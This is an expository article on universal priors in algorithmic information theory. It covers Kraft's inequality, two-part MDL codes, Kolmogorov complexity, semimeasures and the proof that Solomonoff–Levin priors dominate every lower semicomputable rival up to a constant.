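# Universal Priors and Compression Guarantees That Do Not Depend on the Prior

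## How does a prior over hypotheses become a code for data?

Algorithmic information theory measures the information in a single object, such as a string of bits, by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin founded it independently in the 1960s. According to Bédard's *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), Solomonoff wanted a theory of induction, Kolmogorov wanted a definition of information, and Chaitin wanted an account of randomness.

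Compression connects algorithmic information theory to learning. Any regularity in data makes a shorter description possible, so a learner can compare hypotheses by how short a description of the data each one allows. The description must include the hypothesis itself, or the learner could always pick one that simply contains the data. Someone must therefore decide, before the data arrive, how many bits to use for describing each hypothesis. This weighting is the prior, and it looks arbitrary because two sensible people may choose differently. The theory offers a prior whose descriptions are at most a constant number of bits longer than those from any other prior in a very wide class, whatever the data. This guarantee depends on a rule from ordinary coding theory for converting between weights and code lengths.

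### Codes and probabilities

Suppose Alice wants to send Bob messages as strings of 0s and 1s. Before she knows what she will have to send, they agree on a code, which assigns a codeword to every possible message. They need to agree first because, as Grünwald points out in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, anyone who has already seen the data can design a code in which exactly those data have the codeword "1", and nobody learns anything from that. A code fixed in advance can shorten at most a fraction 2^−k of the strings of a given length by more than k bits, so the chance of saving more than 20 bits on a run of fair coin tosses is below one in a million.

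Codewords follow one another without gaps, so Bob has to work out where each one ends. Bédard gives an example with four messages, A, B, C and D. If their codewords are 10, 110, 1 and 0, the stream 110 could mean B, or C followed by A, or C, C and D. If the codewords are instead 0, 10, 110 and 111, no codeword is the beginning of another, which makes this a prefix code. Bob can then read 0111010110 from left to right in only one way, as ADABC, and he recognises each codeword at its last bit. Restricting the choice to prefix codes doesn't require longer codewords, because for every code that Bob can decode without ambiguity there is a prefix code with the same codeword lengths.

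Short codewords are scarce. A prefix code with codeword lengths l₁, l₂, l₃ and so on exists exactly when

2^(−l₁) + 2^(−l₂) + 2^(−l₃) + … ≤ 1.

This is Kraft's inequality. For the code above, the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1, so there is no room for a fifth message. The proof treats each codeword as the first binary digits of a number between 0 and 1. The codeword 10 covers all numbers that begin 0.10, an interval of length 1/4, and in general a codeword of l bits covers an interval of length 2^(−l). Two of these intervals overlap only if one codeword begins the other. This never happens in a prefix code, so the total length of the intervals cannot exceed 1. Conversely, if a list of lengths satisfies the inequality, we can lay the corresponding intervals end to end from 0, longest first, and use the first l binary digits of each interval's left edge as its codeword.

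Priors correspond to codes because the terms of Kraft's sum behave like probabilities. Every prefix code gives a codeword of length l the weight 2^(−l), and these weights add up to at most one. Conversely, every probability distribution p has a prefix code that uses −log₂ p(x) bits for message x, rounded up to a whole number. A message of probability 1/8 gets 3 bits. Rounding adds less than one bit per message, however long the message, so theorists usually ignore it and call −log₂ p(x) the ideal codelength. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), a machine-learning paper, uses the same correspondence to interpret a measure of complexity as a prior.

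If messages really occur with the probabilities p, these lengths are also the shortest on average. Bédard illustrates this with a race between eight horses whose chances of winning are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, and 1/64 for each of the other four. Reporting the winner takes 2 bits on average, compared with 3 bits if all codewords have equal length. Alice and Bob can use the code without believing in p. It works for any data, but the encoding is longer when p fits the data badly.

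### First the hypothesis, then the data

Now suppose Alice has a long sequence and a set of hypotheses, each a probability distribution over sequences. Each hypothesis supplies a code. Alice wants to use the code that is shortest for her sequence, but Bob doesn't know which one that is. Grünwald shows that no single code can match the shortest length for every sequence. If we assign each sequence the highest probability that any hypothesis gives it, the values sum to more than one, so by Kraft's inequality no code has the corresponding lengths. Alice therefore needs extra bits to tell Bob which hypothesis she used.

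A two-part code makes the payment explicit. It names a hypothesis h at the price set by a prior w, and then encodes the data D with the help of h:

L(D; h) = −log₂ w(h) − log₂ p(D | h).

Alice chooses the h with the smallest total. The same formula applies to prediction tasks. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, use it where Alice and Bob both have the same list of inputs and Alice sends only the labels. The data term is then the negative log-likelihood, a standard objective for training neural networks.

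The rule "choose the minimiser" is the simplest form of the minimum description length principle, which Rissanen introduced in *Modeling by Shortest Data Description* (1978). He observed that the number of digits needed to write down a time series depends on the model assumed for it. By minimising that number, he could estimate a model's structure and numerical parameters at once. Wallace and Boulton had published a closely related method, minimum message length, ten years earlier. Researchers have since added other kinds of code, but Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, still consider the two-part code important in practice.

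The minimiser is also the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability, that is, the most probable one once the data are in. Vitányi and Li (2008), in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, derive this from Bayes's rule, by which the posterior probability of h is p(D | h) w(h) / P(D). Taking the negative logarithm gives

−log₂ P(h | D) = L(D; h) + log₂ P(D).

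The last term is the same for every hypothesis, so the hypothesis with the smallest L has the largest posterior. If one hypothesis has a total 10 bits shorter than another's, it is 2^10, or 1,024, times as probable. Bayesians interpret w as a degree of belief. In the minimum description length tradition, Grünwald explains, w is a tool for getting short codes, and one may apply it even to hypotheses that one knows to be false.

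### A thousand coin tosses

Take 1,000 tosses of a coin, of which 700 came up heads. The fair-coin model gives every sequence of that length the probability 2^(−1000), so the data cost 1,000 bits. A model in which heads has probability 0.7 costs

−700 log₂ 0.7 − 300 log₂ 0.3 ≈ 360 + 521 = 881 bits.

That saves 119 bits, but Alice also needs some bits to name the model. Suppose the hypotheses are the nine coins in Grünwald's example, with probabilities of heads from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. Under a uniform prior, naming any one of them takes log₂ 9 bits, a little over 3. The total is then 884 bits for the 0.7 coin and 1,003 for the fair coin.

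Suppose instead that Alice and Bob had settled on a prior that gives the 0.7 coin a weight of 2^(−50) and shares the rest equally among the other eight. Naming the 0.7 coin now takes 50 bits, which raises its total to 931. The extra 47 bits come from the prior alone. The 0.6 coin fits the data worse, at 912 bits, but takes only 3 bits to name, so its total of 915 bits is now the smallest. Its posterior probability is nearly 60,000 times that of the 0.7 coin.

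More tosses with the same share of heads put this right:

| Tosses | 0.7 coin, uniform prior | 0.7 coin, weight 2^(−50) | 0.6 coin, same skewed prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 884 bits | 931 bits | 915 bits |
| 10,000 | 8,816 bits | 8,863 bits | 9,128 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 881,294 bits | 881,341 bits | 912,457 bits |

From about 1,500 tosses on, the 0.7 coin gives the shorter message even under the prior that disfavors it. Its message lengths under the two priors always differ by 47 bits, which is 5 per cent of the message at 1,000 tosses and about 0.005 per cent at a million.

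This table shows that a bad prior can mislead a learner who has little data. Nothing in the two-part code rules out such a prior. Grünwald says that, given a hypothesis, there is only one reasonable code for the data, but he finds no comparable rule for coding the hypotheses themselves. The table also shows that the harm has a limit, which can be calculated before the first toss and holds for every sequence of heads and tails. Grünwald reports that for a wide variety of model classes, any fixed code for the hypotheses will eventually lead to the true one, if it is among them, though how much data this takes depends on the code.

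The ceiling holds only if the prior gives the hypothesis some weight, because a weight of zero makes the overhead infinite, however much data there is. A single ceiling for every hypothesis also requires a finite list, such as the nine here. A uniform prior is impossible on an infinite list, since equal positive weights would add up to infinity. Grünwald's simple code for whole numbers instead uses 2 log₂ k + 1 bits for hypothesis number k. The overhead is then a constant for each hypothesis, but no single constant bounds it for the whole list, and someone still has to decide which hypothesis gets number 1.

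### Programs as codes

The founders of algorithmic information theory made the choice of code lengths less arbitrary by using a programming language as the code. *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information* (Kolmogorov, 1968) presents this algorithmic approach alongside the combinatorial and probabilistic ones. An example from Grünwald shows its appeal. A one-line loop can print a 10,000-bit sequence that repeats 0001 over and over, but for 10,000 tosses of a fair coin there is almost certainly no program much shorter than one that quotes them in full.

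The exact definition uses Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes according to a finite table of rules. A prefix Turing machine reads its program in one direction from a separate tape that holds only 0s and 1s. No blank marks the end of the program, so the machine must determine from the program's own bits where to stop reading. If it halts after reading a program q, it never reads the rest of a longer program that begins with q. The programs on which it halts therefore form a prefix code, and Kraft's inequality applies to their lengths. A program's length l gives it a weight of 2^(−l), even if no one intended that weight as a prior.

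All prefix Turing machines can be listed as T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on. A universal machine takes an index i followed by a program q, and computes whatever Tᵢ would compute from q. The index must be encoded so that its end is clear. Bédard writes as many 0s as the index has binary digits, then a 1, then the digits, so 101 becomes 0001101 and an index of m digits takes 2m + 1 bits. With one such universal machine fixed as the reference machine, the Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that makes this machine print x and halt. *Meaningful Information* stresses that this shortest program is also a two-part code, consisting of a description of a machine followed by a program from which that machine reconstructs x.

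Complexity is also defined for functions. K(f) is the length of the shortest program that, for every input x supplied on a separate tape, outputs f(x) and halts. If no program computes f, then K(f) is infinite. Shaw and colleagues need this version because their hypotheses are functions from inputs to the numbers that determine a probability for each label. It assigns a complexity to each hypothesis without anyone having to list the hypotheses. For example, a coin with bias 0.7 has a short program, while a coin whose bias has a thousand patternless digits almost certainly has a long one.

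The invariance theorem limits how much all of this depends on the reference machine. Let q be the shortest program for x on some other universal machine V. On the reference machine, place in front of q an interpreter for V, a program that carries out V's instructions one by one. The combined program prints x, and it is longer than q by the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every x. So the complexity of x on the reference machine exceeds its complexity on V by at most a constant. Exchanging the machines gives the reverse bound. Bédard illustrates this with Lisp and Python. The shortest programs for a string in the two languages never differ in length by more than a fixed number of bits, although that number may be large, and people disagree about how much this matters. The argument requires that the simulation add only a fixed preamble. A universal machine that read its programs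 in unary notation, with a number written as that many 1s, could still simulate every other machine, but the theorem would fail for it.

Results of this kind are common enough to have their own notation. Shaw and colleagues write f(x) ≤⁺ g(x) if there is a single constant c such that f(x) < g(x) + c for all x, and f(x) =⁺ g(x) if the relation holds in both directions. For example, a string x of n bits satisfies K(x) ≤⁺ n + 2 log₂ n, because a program can contain the string itself and use the logarithmic term to encode where it ends. That term can't be dropped, because it grows with n. The two totals for the 0.7 coin are equal in this notation because the 47-bit difference between them does not depend on the tosses, and the same would be true of any constant difference, however large.

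No program can compute K. If one could, we could use it to write a program of about 2 log₂ B bits plus a constant that finds and prints a string of complexity greater than B. For large B this is a contradiction, because the program would be shorter than the complexity of the string it prints. The length of any program that prints x and halts is an upper bound on K(x), and running more programs for longer brings the bound down towards K(x). But as Gács notes in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021), we never know how far the bound still is from the true value.

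Gács also states that if μ is a computable probability distribution, then K(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + K(μ) + c, where c depends on neither x nor μ. If μ is the distribution of 1,000 tosses of the 0.7 coin, the sequence with 700 heads has a complexity of at most 881 bits, plus the length of the shortest program that computes μ, plus c. The length of that program replaces the 3 bits or 50 bits that Alice and Bob had to agree on, so they have no weight left to choose once they agree on a reference machine.

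## Why is a universal prior built from semimeasures approximated from below?

The weights 2^(−K(x)) defined by a reference machine add up to less than one, and no program can compute them. A prior needs both properties to do about as well as every prior in a wide class, even though they look like defects that a tidier definition would remove.

A prior P dominates a prior Q if there is a constant c > 0 such that P(x) ≥ c · Q(x) for every x. The codelength of any x under P is then at most log₂(1/c) bits longer than under Q. If c is 1/1,000, it is at most about 10 bits longer. A prior is universal for a class if it belongs to the class and dominates every member of it.

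The class should contain every prior that anyone could actually use. The class of all probability distributions that a program can compute has no universal member, though it is the obvious candidate. Solomonoff proposed several ways of building a universal predictor in 1964, and Kolmogorov's student Leonid Levin made the idea rigorous around 1970 (Sterkenburg, 2026, *Solomonoff Induction*). Levin's framework enlarges the class by allowing probabilities that add up to less than one and by requiring only that a program can approximate them from below.

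### How probability goes missing

Suppose a program tosses a fair coin. On heads it prints 0 and halts. On tails it runs another program R, and prints 1 if R ever halts. If R halts, the outputs 0 and 1 each have probability 1/2. If R runs forever, 0 still has probability 1/2, but 1 has probability zero, and the other half of the probability belongs to no output. No algorithm can determine for every R which case holds, because the halting problem is undecidable.

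A semimeasure on finite strings is a function that gives each string x a weight w(x) ≥ 0, with all the weights adding up to at most one. If they add up to exactly one, w is an ordinary probability distribution, also called a measure.

Data that arrive bit by bit need a second version of the definition. Here ν(x) stands for the probability that the sequence begins with x, so the strings 0, 01 and 010 can all describe the same sequence, and there is no point in adding up their probabilities. The conditions are instead that the empty string has ν at most 1 and that, for every x,

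ν(x) ≥ ν(x0) + ν(x1).

For a measure, both hold with equality. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives a simple case in which they do not both do so. Its ν gives the empty string probability 1 and every string of n ≥ 1 bits probability 2^(−n−1). The strings 0 and 1 get 1/4 each, so half the probability is lost before the first bit, and none is lost after that. A program with this behaviour tosses a coin once. If it lands heads, the program never prints anything, and otherwise it prints fair coin tosses forever. In general, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains, the gap between the two sides at x is the probability that the output ends at exactly x. The program may halt there, or it may compute forever without printing another bit.

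### Computable, lower semicomputable, limit-computable

A function f is computable if some program, given any x and any tolerance ε > 0, halts with a number within ε of f(x). For example, the probability that a coin with bias 0.7 produces a given string of tosses is computable.

Lower semicomputability is a weaker requirement than computability. A program must produce estimates of f(x) that never fall and that converge to f(x), but it need not bound the remaining error. One example is the probability that the coin-tossing program above prints 1, as a function of R. We can estimate this probability by running R for longer and longer, with the estimate at 0 while R runs and jumping to 1/2 if R halts. While the estimate is 0, we cannot tell from it whether it will stay there.

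*Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) proves that the example is typical. We can run any randomised program for n steps on each of the 2^n possible sequences of n tosses and calculate the share on which it halts with output i. This share never falls as n grows, and it converges to the probability of i. Conversely, every lower semicomputable semimeasure on finite strings is the output distribution of some randomised program. The program treats its tosses as the binary digits of a random number between 0 and 1. Whenever the estimated weight of an output rises, the program reserves for that output an unused piece of the interval whose length equals the rise. There is always room because the weights total at most one. Once the tosses place the random number inside a reserved piece, the program prints the corresponding output. If the number falls in a part of the interval that is never reserved,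 the program runs for ever.

*Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory* (2010), an English translation of Levin's early work, gives the same equivalence for processes that turn random input into sequences. These processes are monotone Turing machines, which read coin tosses one at a time and print bits that they can't erase. By a theorem in Gács, every lower semicomputable semimeasure on the beginnings of sequences is the output distribution of a monotone machine.

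Limit-computable, or approximable, functions are the weakest of the three kinds. Their estimates must converge but may go up and down. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, liken a program that produces such estimates to an anytime algorithm. We can stop it at any time and take its current answer, which will be close to the true value if it has run long enough, but we do not know how long that is. Their examples come from Solomonoff's prior M, where M(x) is the probability that a universal monotone machine fed coin tosses prints something beginning with x. M is lower semicomputable. The probability it gives to a 1 after x is M(x1)/M(x), and the estimate of this quotient rises when the estimate of the numerator rises and falls when the estimate of the denominator rises. Leike and Hutter prove that this conditional probability is limit-computable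 but not lower semicomputable.

### Why computable measures are not enough

The argument against computable measures goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who used it in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's programme of inductive logic. Sterkenburg gives a short modern version, which starts with any computable measure μ on sequences. We can assume that μ gives every string positive probability, since otherwise it would not even dominate the fair coin. We then build a sequence one bit at a time. At each step, we compute the probabilities that μ gives to 0 and to 1 as the next bit. These add up to one, so at least one of them is at most 1/2, and we append a bit whose probability is at most 1/2.

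By construction, μ gives the first n bits of this sequence a probability of at most 2^(−n), which is 1/1,024 after 10 bits. The construction is a program, so the sequence is computable, and so is the measure ρ that predicts it with certainty. To dominate ρ, μ would need a positive constant c with 2^(−n) ≥ c for every n, and no such constant exists. The codelength under μ therefore grows by at least one bit with each bit of the sequence, while the codelength under ρ stays at zero.

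After n bits, of which k were 1s, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next bit probability (k + 1)/(n + 2) of being a 1. Suppose we always take the less probable bit, and take 0 when there is a tie. Both bits start with probability 1/2, so we take 0. Another 0 now has probability 2/3, so we take 1. The probabilities are then equal again, and the pattern repeats. The result is 010101…, which a one-line program can print. Laplace's rule gives the first 10 bits a probability of 1/2,772, and a code based on it needs about 1,005 bits for the first 1,000. A better measure could give this sequence a high probability, but the same procedure would produce another sequence that it predicts badly.

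A program that knows two nearly equal probabilities only to within a tolerance can't always tell which is smaller. Hutter (2005), in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, therefore allows a margin ε. The program picks the bit that looks less probable, whose true probability is then at most 1/2 + ε. The probability of n bits chosen this way is at most (1/2 + ε)^n, which still shrinks to zero as n grows.

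A prior over a numbered list of hypotheses assigns weights to single objects rather than sequences, so it needs its own version of the argument. Suppose a program computes the weights P(1), P(2), … as exact fractions. Hutter divides the whole numbers into blocks, the nth running from 2^(n−1) to 2^n − 1, and picks the number in each block with the least weight under P. Since the nth block has 2^(n−1) members, that weight is at most 1/2^(n−1). A rival prior Q gives the chosen number the weight 1/(n(n + 1)) and the rest of the block nothing. These weights add up to one, so Q is a computable measure. Q gives the chosen number more than 1,200 times the weight that P does in the 20th block, and more than 570,000 times in the 30th. Computing P only to within a tolerance does not avoid the problem, because every such prior that is positive everywhere has a counterpart with exact fractions as weights,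 each at least a third as large.

A single measure can still dominate all the computable measures. Because there are only countably many programs, we can build one by giving each computable measure a positive weight and adding them up. The diagonal argument shows only that this sum is not computable.

### Why the total must fall short of one

Relaxing the demand for computability while keeping the total at one gains nothing, because a lower semicomputable measure is already computable. Gács proves this by raising the estimates until their sum exceeds 1 − ε. Less than ε of the total then remains, so no single estimate can be more than ε too low. This provides the error bound that approximation from below otherwise lacks.

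For measures on sequences, Hutter uses the strings of one length in the same way. Suppose the lower bounds for 00, 01 and 10 have each reached 0.24. These three strings have a total probability of at least 0.72, so 11 can have at most 0.28. As the lower bounds on the other strings rise, the upper bound on 11 falls, and the upper and lower bounds on 11 converge to its true probability. The diagonal argument therefore applies to every lower semicomputable measure.

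A computable semimeasure cannot be a universal prior either, even if its total falls short of one. When some probability is lost at each step, one of the two possible next bits still gets half or less, so the construction works as before. Hutter's theorem states that no computable semimeasure dominates all computable measures. A universal prior must therefore be incomputable, and if it is to remain approximable from below, it must lose some probability. On finite strings, even the amount lost is incomputable, because if a program could compute the total to any accuracy, Gács's trick would work with that total in place of one.

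The diagonal argument fails once both requirements are dropped. Let ξ be a lower semicomputable semimeasure. A program that builds the troublesome sequence for ξ must repeatedly find a next bit to which ξ assigns conditional probability of at most 1/2. At some stage the estimates may be 0.02 for x0 and 0.01 for x1, which suggests choosing 1, but the estimate for x1 may later rise to 0.05. There is no stage at which the program can safely choose a bit. The troublesome sequence still exists for a universal ξ, but no program prints it, and the measure that predicts it with certainty lies outside the class that ξ must dominate.

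Researchers do not agree on what the missing probability means. Wyeth and Hutter discuss three readings. It may be the chance that the sequence ends, which work on artificial agents has interpreted as a chance of death. It may be a fault in predictors that stop producing output. Or it may represent ignorance, as probability that could be divided among the continuations in any way. They know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a chance of death. Sterkenburg considers the semimeasure primarily a formal device for obtaining a class with universal elements. The argument above supports his view, because it shows that some probability must be missing and assumes nothing about the source of the data.

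### Listing every semimeasure

Building a universal element by summing the members of a class also requires a list of them, and a program must generate that list if the sum is to be approximable. No program can generate such a list for the computable measures. If one could list them as μ₁, μ₂, μ₃, …, the sum μ₁/2 + μ₂/4 + μ₃/8 + … would be a computable measure, because its first k terms give its value to within 2^(−k). It would also dominate every computable measure, which the diagonal argument rules out.

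Sterkenburg compares this with an older fact about functions on the whole numbers. No program can list all the computable functions that are defined everywhere. If f₁, f₂, f₃, … were such a list, the function whose value at i is fᵢ(i) + 1 would be computable and defined everywhere, yet differ from every function on the list. If we also admit functions that are undefined for some inputs, a program can list them all by listing all programs. The contradiction disappears because fᵢ(i) may be undefined. *Quantum Algorithmic Entropy* likewise introduces semimeasures because the computable measures, though general enough, have no universal member.

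For semimeasures on finite strings, Gács constructs the list by trimming. He treats the output of every program as a stream of lower bounds of the form "the weight of x is at least y/z". The estimate for x at stage t is the largest bound output for x so far, or zero if there is none. Only the first t strings may have a positive estimate at that stage. Every nonnegative lower semicomputable weighting comes from some program in this way, but so do many weightings whose total is far above one, and no test can exclude these in advance.

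The trimming makes such a test unnecessary. At each stage, only finitely many estimates are positive, so their total can be computed. The trimmed weighting is updated to the new estimates if the total is at most one, and otherwise stays as it was. Suppose that a program assigns a weight of 1/2 to every string, adding one string per stage. The total is 1/2 at the first stage and 1 at the second. At the third it would be 3/2, so the trimmed version keeps the weights 1/2 and 1/2 for the first two strings and zero for all others. Because estimates never fall, the total stays above one and the trimmed version never changes again. If a program's weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the total never exceeds one, so trimming leaves its semimeasure unchanged. The finished list therefore contains only semimeasures, and it contains every lower semicomputable one, many of them repeatedly.

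The same method can't produce a list of measures. Trimming removes excess weight, but bringing a total up to one would require determining at some stage that no more weight was coming. Wyeth and Hutter make the related point that no algorithm can determine which programs compute true probability measures, so a list that includes all of these measures must include defective members too. For semimeasures on beginnings, the list comes from the monotone machines, which a program can list just as it can list ordinary Turing machines.

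With such a list, a program can run all the approximations in parallel and add them up with suitable weights. The sum is also lower semicomputable, so the dominating element belongs to the class.

### Which classes have a dominating element?

Would some other class have done as well? Hutter (2003), in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, set out to answer this for seven classes of measures and semimeasures, and the 2005 paper gives the proofs. For each of the 49 ordered pairs, he determined whether one class has a member that dominates every member of the other. The pairs reduce to a few basic cases, and the answers are the same for finite strings and for beginnings of sequences:

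| Is there a dominating element that is a… | for all computable measures? | for all lower semicomputable semimeasures? | for all limit-computable measures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| computable measure or semimeasure | no | no | no |
| lower semicomputable semimeasure | yes | yes | no |
| limit-computable measure | yes | yes | no |

The middle row is Levin's result. The "yes" entries in the bottom row come from Solomonoff and show that the leak can be repaired, though with a drawback. On finite strings, the repair is to divide every weight of a universal semimeasure by the sum of the weights. That sum is less than one, so every weight grows, and the new prior still dominates everything the old one did. On sequences, Solomonoff's normalisation rescales the probabilities of the two continuations at each step, keeping their ratio. If a universal semimeasure gives x a probability of 0.10, x0 a probability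 of 0.06 and x1 a probability of 0.02, the normalised version predicts that x is followed by 0 with probability 0.75 and by 1 with probability 0.25.

The normalised prior is not lower semicomputable, meaning it cannot be approximated from below. This is because it is a measure, and a lower semicomputable measure would be computable, which the normalised prior is not. Its estimates are quotients of rising estimates, so they can rise or fall. It is limit-computable, but it lies outside the class of lower semicomputable semimeasures that it dominates.

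Leike and Hutter examined a different repair, removing from M the contribution of every program that prints only finitely many bits. This repair is worse because whether a program's weight should count depends on what the program does over an infinite time. For example, it may print a few bits and then start a search that could never end. They construct a universal machine for which the resulting prior is not even limit-computable.

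Extending the theory to the limit-computable measures also fails, as the last column shows. Hutter's proof uses the fact that a function is limit-computable exactly when a program could compute it with an oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program halts. The diagonal argument works unchanged for programs with an oracle, so no limit-computable semimeasure dominates all limit-computable measures.

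Among Hutter's seven classes, the lower semicomputable semimeasures are therefore the largest that a limit-computable prior can dominate. Hutter cites a wider class that such a prior can also dominate, Jürgen Schmidhuber's cumulatively enumerable semimeasures, which also contains a universal element. There is no largest class of this kind, because every limit-computable prior fails to dominate some limit-computable measure. Averaging the prior with that measure gives a new limit-computable prior that dominates the measure and everything the original prior did.

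## Why does one prior dominate all the others, and at what cost?

The average of two priors dominates both of them. If P gives a file the probability 2^(−500) and Q gives it 2^(−300), their average gives it at least 2^(−301), so a code based on the average needs at most one bit more than the better of the two. A universal prior is a weighted average of infinitely many priors, and it dominates each of them. The weights cannot all be equal, and the smaller a prior's weight, the more bits the universal code may need beyond the code based on that prior.

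### Adding up the list

Let ν₁, ν₂, ν₃, … be the trimmed list of all lower semicomputable semimeasures. Choose positive weights w₁, w₂, w₃, … that add up to at most one, such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and define

ξ(x) = w₁ν₁(x) + w₂ν₂(x) + w₃ν₃(x) + …

This sum is a semimeasure. On finite strings, the values of each νᵢ add up to at most one, so νᵢ contributes at most wᵢ to the total of ξ. The weights add up to at most one, so the total is also at most one. On beginnings of sequences, every νᵢ satisfies νᵢ(x) ≥ νᵢ(x0) + νᵢ(x1). Multiplying by wᵢ and adding over all i gives the same inequality for ξ.

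The sum is also lower semicomputable. At stage t, a program takes the first t semimeasures on the list, computes the stage-t estimate of each at x, multiplies the estimates by their weights and adds the results. The old terms never fall and the new term is never negative, so the total never falls. It converges to ξ(x) because the missing terms add at most the sum of the remaining weights, which shrinks to zero as t grows. Gács considers this the only step in the proof that takes work, and it requires a list that a program can generate.

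Dominance now follows in one line. No term is negative, so dropping all terms except the j-th can only make the sum smaller:

ξ(x) ≥ wⱼνⱼ(x) for every x.

Taking negative logarithms turns this into a statement about codes:

−log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ νⱼ(x) + log₂(1/wⱼ).

The ideal codelength of any string under ξ exceeds its ideal codelength under νⱼ by at most log₂(1/wⱼ) bits. The proof requires no assumption about where the string came from.

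### What a rival costs

Coding a file with the mixture takes at most log₂(1/wⱼ) more bits than coding it with the prior νⱼ, and this bound depends on how we choose the weights. Vitányi (2013), in *Conditional Kolmogorov complexity and universal probability*, first suggests wⱼ = 2^(−j). The bound for the millionth prior is then a million bits, which is useless for a million-bit file. The weights 1/(j(j + 1)) also add up to one, and they reduce that bound to about 40 bits.

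Vitányi then chooses the weights 2^(−K(j)). They add up to at most one by Kraft's inequality, and they are lower semicomputable because K(j) can be approximated from above. Under these weights the penalty is K(j) bits, which is small whenever j has a short description, however large j is. For rival number 2^1000, the penalty is about 2,000 bits under the weights 1/(j(j + 1)), but under the new weights it is at most a constant more than the penalty for rival number 1,000.

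Each position on the list belongs to a program, so a short program for computing a rival gives a short description of its position. The penalty is therefore at most about the rival's complexity. Hutter states the result as M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(ρ)) · ρ(x), up to a constant factor, for every lower semicomputable semimeasure ρ. Many programs compute the same semimeasure, so a rival appears on the list repeatedly and the weights of its copies add up. Four copies with a weight of 1/1,024 each give a penalty of 8 bits, while a single copy would give 10.

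If the shortest program for a rival compressor has 100 bits, the universal prior needs at most 100 bits more than the rival, plus a constant, to encode any file. For example, if the rival compresses a file of a million bits to 200,000 bits, the universal prior needs at most 200,100 plus the constant. The extra 100 bits are only 0.01 per cent of the original file, but they would be 10 per cent of a file of 1,000 bits, and for a string of 100 bits the bound is useless. The bound is also weak against a large rival. If a compressor's shortest program takes up a megabyte, or 8 million bits, dominance alone doesn't prevent it from compressing every file of a million bits much better than the universal prior does.

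Any other prior would also need extra bits compared with some rival. Suppose we have a million different strings and, for each one, a rival prior that gives it probability one and so encodes it in zero bits. Whatever prior we use must give at least one of these strings a probability of no more than one in a million, so it needs at least about 20 bits more than that string's rival to encode it.

### Random bits as programs

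Levin's construction adds up hypotheses. An earlier one starts from programs. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, based the prior probability of a sequence on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine print it. In its modern form, the prior probability of x is the probability that the machine prints x when fair coin tosses supply its program. The tosses spell out a particular program p of length l(p) with probability 2^(−l(p)), so for finite strings

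Q(x) = the sum of 2^(−l(p)) over all programs p that print x.

Like the output distribution of any randomised program, Q is lower semicomputable. Vitányi stresses that the machine must be a prefix machine. On an ordinary Turing machine, one program can be the beginning of another, so the sum may be infinite. For example, if every string were a halting program, the 2^n programs of length n would contribute 2^n · 2^(−n) = 1 to the sum for every n.

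Q dominates every rival because of the way a universal machine works. It first reads a codeword for an index i, and then does whatever machine Tᵢ would do with the rest of the input. In Bédard's encoding the codeword for index 5 is 0001101, so the first seven tosses select T₅ with probability 1/128. The tosses after that are still fair, so from then on the machine prints x with the probability Q₅(x) that T₅ would print it. Adding over all indices gives

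Q(x) = 2^(−l₁)Q₁(x) + 2^(−l₂)Q₂(x) + 2^(−l₃)Q₃(x) + …

where lᵢ is the length of the codeword for index i. This is a weighted sum of the same kind as ξ. Every lower semicomputable semimeasure on finite strings is the output distribution of some prefix machine, so every rival appears in it, at a price no higher than the length of the codeword for its machine. The same argument with monotone machines shows that M is universal for sequences.

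Solomonoff did not have this proof. He described four models, thought the first was probably equivalent to the others, and said in his abstract that he had few rigorous results. According to Hutter, Solomonoff's definition also had a flaw, which Levin fixed. Levin's version appeared in his 1970 survey with Zvonkin, *The Complexity of Finite Objects*. In *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach*, Levin lists "universal probability" as his own addition to a family of about ten quantities similar to complexity.

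Solomonoff and Levin wanted the prior for different reasons. *A Generalized Characterization of Algorithmic Probability* (Sterkenburg, 2015) describes Solomonoff as looking for an objective starting point for inductive inference. Levin called the prior an a priori probability because it dominates all the others. Assuming that a sequence is a random draw from it is, in a precise sense, the weakest randomness assumption one can make.

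### Do the constructions give the same priors?

The random-program priors and the mixtures each dominate the other, so textbooks often treat them as interchangeable. For priors on sequences, Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) proved a stronger result in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, that the two constructions give exactly the same set of priors, leaving aside the value at the empty string.

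The sum over indices above shows that every random-program prior is a mixture. For the converse, we need a machine that selects each hypothesis with probability equal to its weight in the mixture. Suppose νᵢ has weight 5/8. Since 5/8 = 1/2 + 1/8, we make the machine simulate Tᵢ after either of two codewords, one of 1 bit and one of 3 bits. If a program can only approximate the weight from below, we add another codeword each time the estimate rises. Kraft's inequality ensures there are enough codewords for all hypotheses.

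Sterkenburg found a gap in this proof. A universal machine must be able to simulate every machine, but the construction guarantees only one machine for each semimeasure, and a machine that is not universal can have the same output distribution as one that is. We can fix this with any universal machine V. Its output distribution occurs somewhere on the list, so we put V in that position. None of the probabilities change, and the new machine can simulate every machine through V.

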